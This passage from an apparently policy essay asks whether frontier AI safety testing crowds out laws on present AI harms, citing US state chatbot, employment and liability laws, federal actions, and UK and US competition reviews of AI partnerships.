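California's record in 2025 could mislead someone who looked at only two bills. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the frontier safety law, in September. Two weeks later he vetoed SB 7, which would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. He objected that it would impose duties on businesses that used even harmless tools. But that October he also signed several laws of the kinds that critics say testing displaces:

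- SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and lets injured users sue.
- AB 316 stops a company from defending itself in court by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously.
- AB 325 makes it easier to sue companies that coordinate prices through shared software.

In September 2026, the same month as the bills on independent verification and AI auditors, California also banned employers from relying solely on AI when deciding to dismiss a worker.

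New York has required companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thinking since November 2025. Illinois banned AI therapy without a licensed professional in August 2025, almost a year before it passed its audit law for frontier developers.

This counts against severe crowding out, but active legislatures tend to pass more laws of every kind. California might have passed a stronger workplace law sooner if nobody had worried about catastrophe. Colorado had no frontier testing law, yet in 2025 it postponed its law on discriminatory AI decisions from February to June 2026, after businesses and the governor had pressed for changes. That delay therefore didn't require competition from testing.

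Congress has passed a law against one present harm of AI, but none that requires safety testing. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked an order by Joe Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests and had told federal agencies to guard against discrimination by AI. The federal preemption that the industry wants could similarly remove state laws on both testing and present harms.

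### Competition inquiries

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, a month after the country hosted the first international summit on AI safety. It then examined Microsoft's deals with Mistral and Inflection AI, and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The CMA concluded that it had no jurisdiction over four of these five deals, according to the law firm Weil. It cleared the Inflection deal because Inflection was not a strong enough competitor for its loss to matter.

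British merger law applies only if one company gains a new level of control over another. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI for 15 months, although its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) shows that the formal inquiry opened on 4 March 2025 and closed the next day. The CMA found that Microsoft had not moved from influencing OpenAI to controlling it. According to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*, Joel Bamford, a CMA executive director, cautioned that this finding did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

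Politics may have made the CMA more cautious. The government wanted it to support economic growth, and in January 2025 replaced its chairman with a former head of Amazon's British business. Ministers then proposed to limit the CMA's broad powers to review mergers. These decisions did not depend on a belief that capability tests had made competition policy unnecessary.

In Britain, however, one kind of work clearly displaced another within an institution. When the government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it said the institute would study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to loss of human control. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and focused it on crime and threats to national security. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, objected that the new remit left out bias. The renamed body kept its tests for weapons and cyberattacks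 but dropped work on bias, a present harm. Ministers made that choice, and there is no evidence that donors asked for it.

The CMA has since applied newer powers over dominant digital companies to AI. In June 2026 it required Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI search features, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*. In October the CMA proposed similar oversight of Microsoft's business software, which it will decide on by February. It also plans to examine whether other AI products can compete fairly with Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

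In 2024, America's Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff report of January 2025 did not judge whether the partnerships harmed competition. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said in the FTC announcement that such partnerships could lock companies in and deprive start-ups of what they need. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported publication but told readers to skip or distrust the section on possible future effects, because he thought the study was too narrow. He warned against both rushing to regulate AI and letting the technology giants control AI developers to protect themselves from competition.

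Ferguson now chairs the FTC and has continued a broad investigation of Microsoft that Khan began. About a third of the questions the agency sent Microsoft in late 2024 concerned AI, including whether Microsoft had cancelled its own projects after investing in OpenAI. In early 2026 the FTC demanded information from at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) describes a separate FTC investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and others, which concerns risks to consumers rather than the partnerships.

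The Justice Department sought a structural remedy in the Google search case that would have made Google sell its investments in AI companies, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected in court, openly defending its commercial interests. In March 2025 the department dropped the request, saying that a forced sale could have unintended consequences in a changing market. This stated reason was unrelated to safety testing.

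*AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that the department is also looking into a newer deal, Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, and that ten civil society groups have asked European authorities to investigate it. Hugging Face's annual revenue of about $150 million is too low to trigger a normal EU merger review. The EU's top court is due to rule in December on whether regulators could review an earlier Nvidia purchase that also fell below the threshold.
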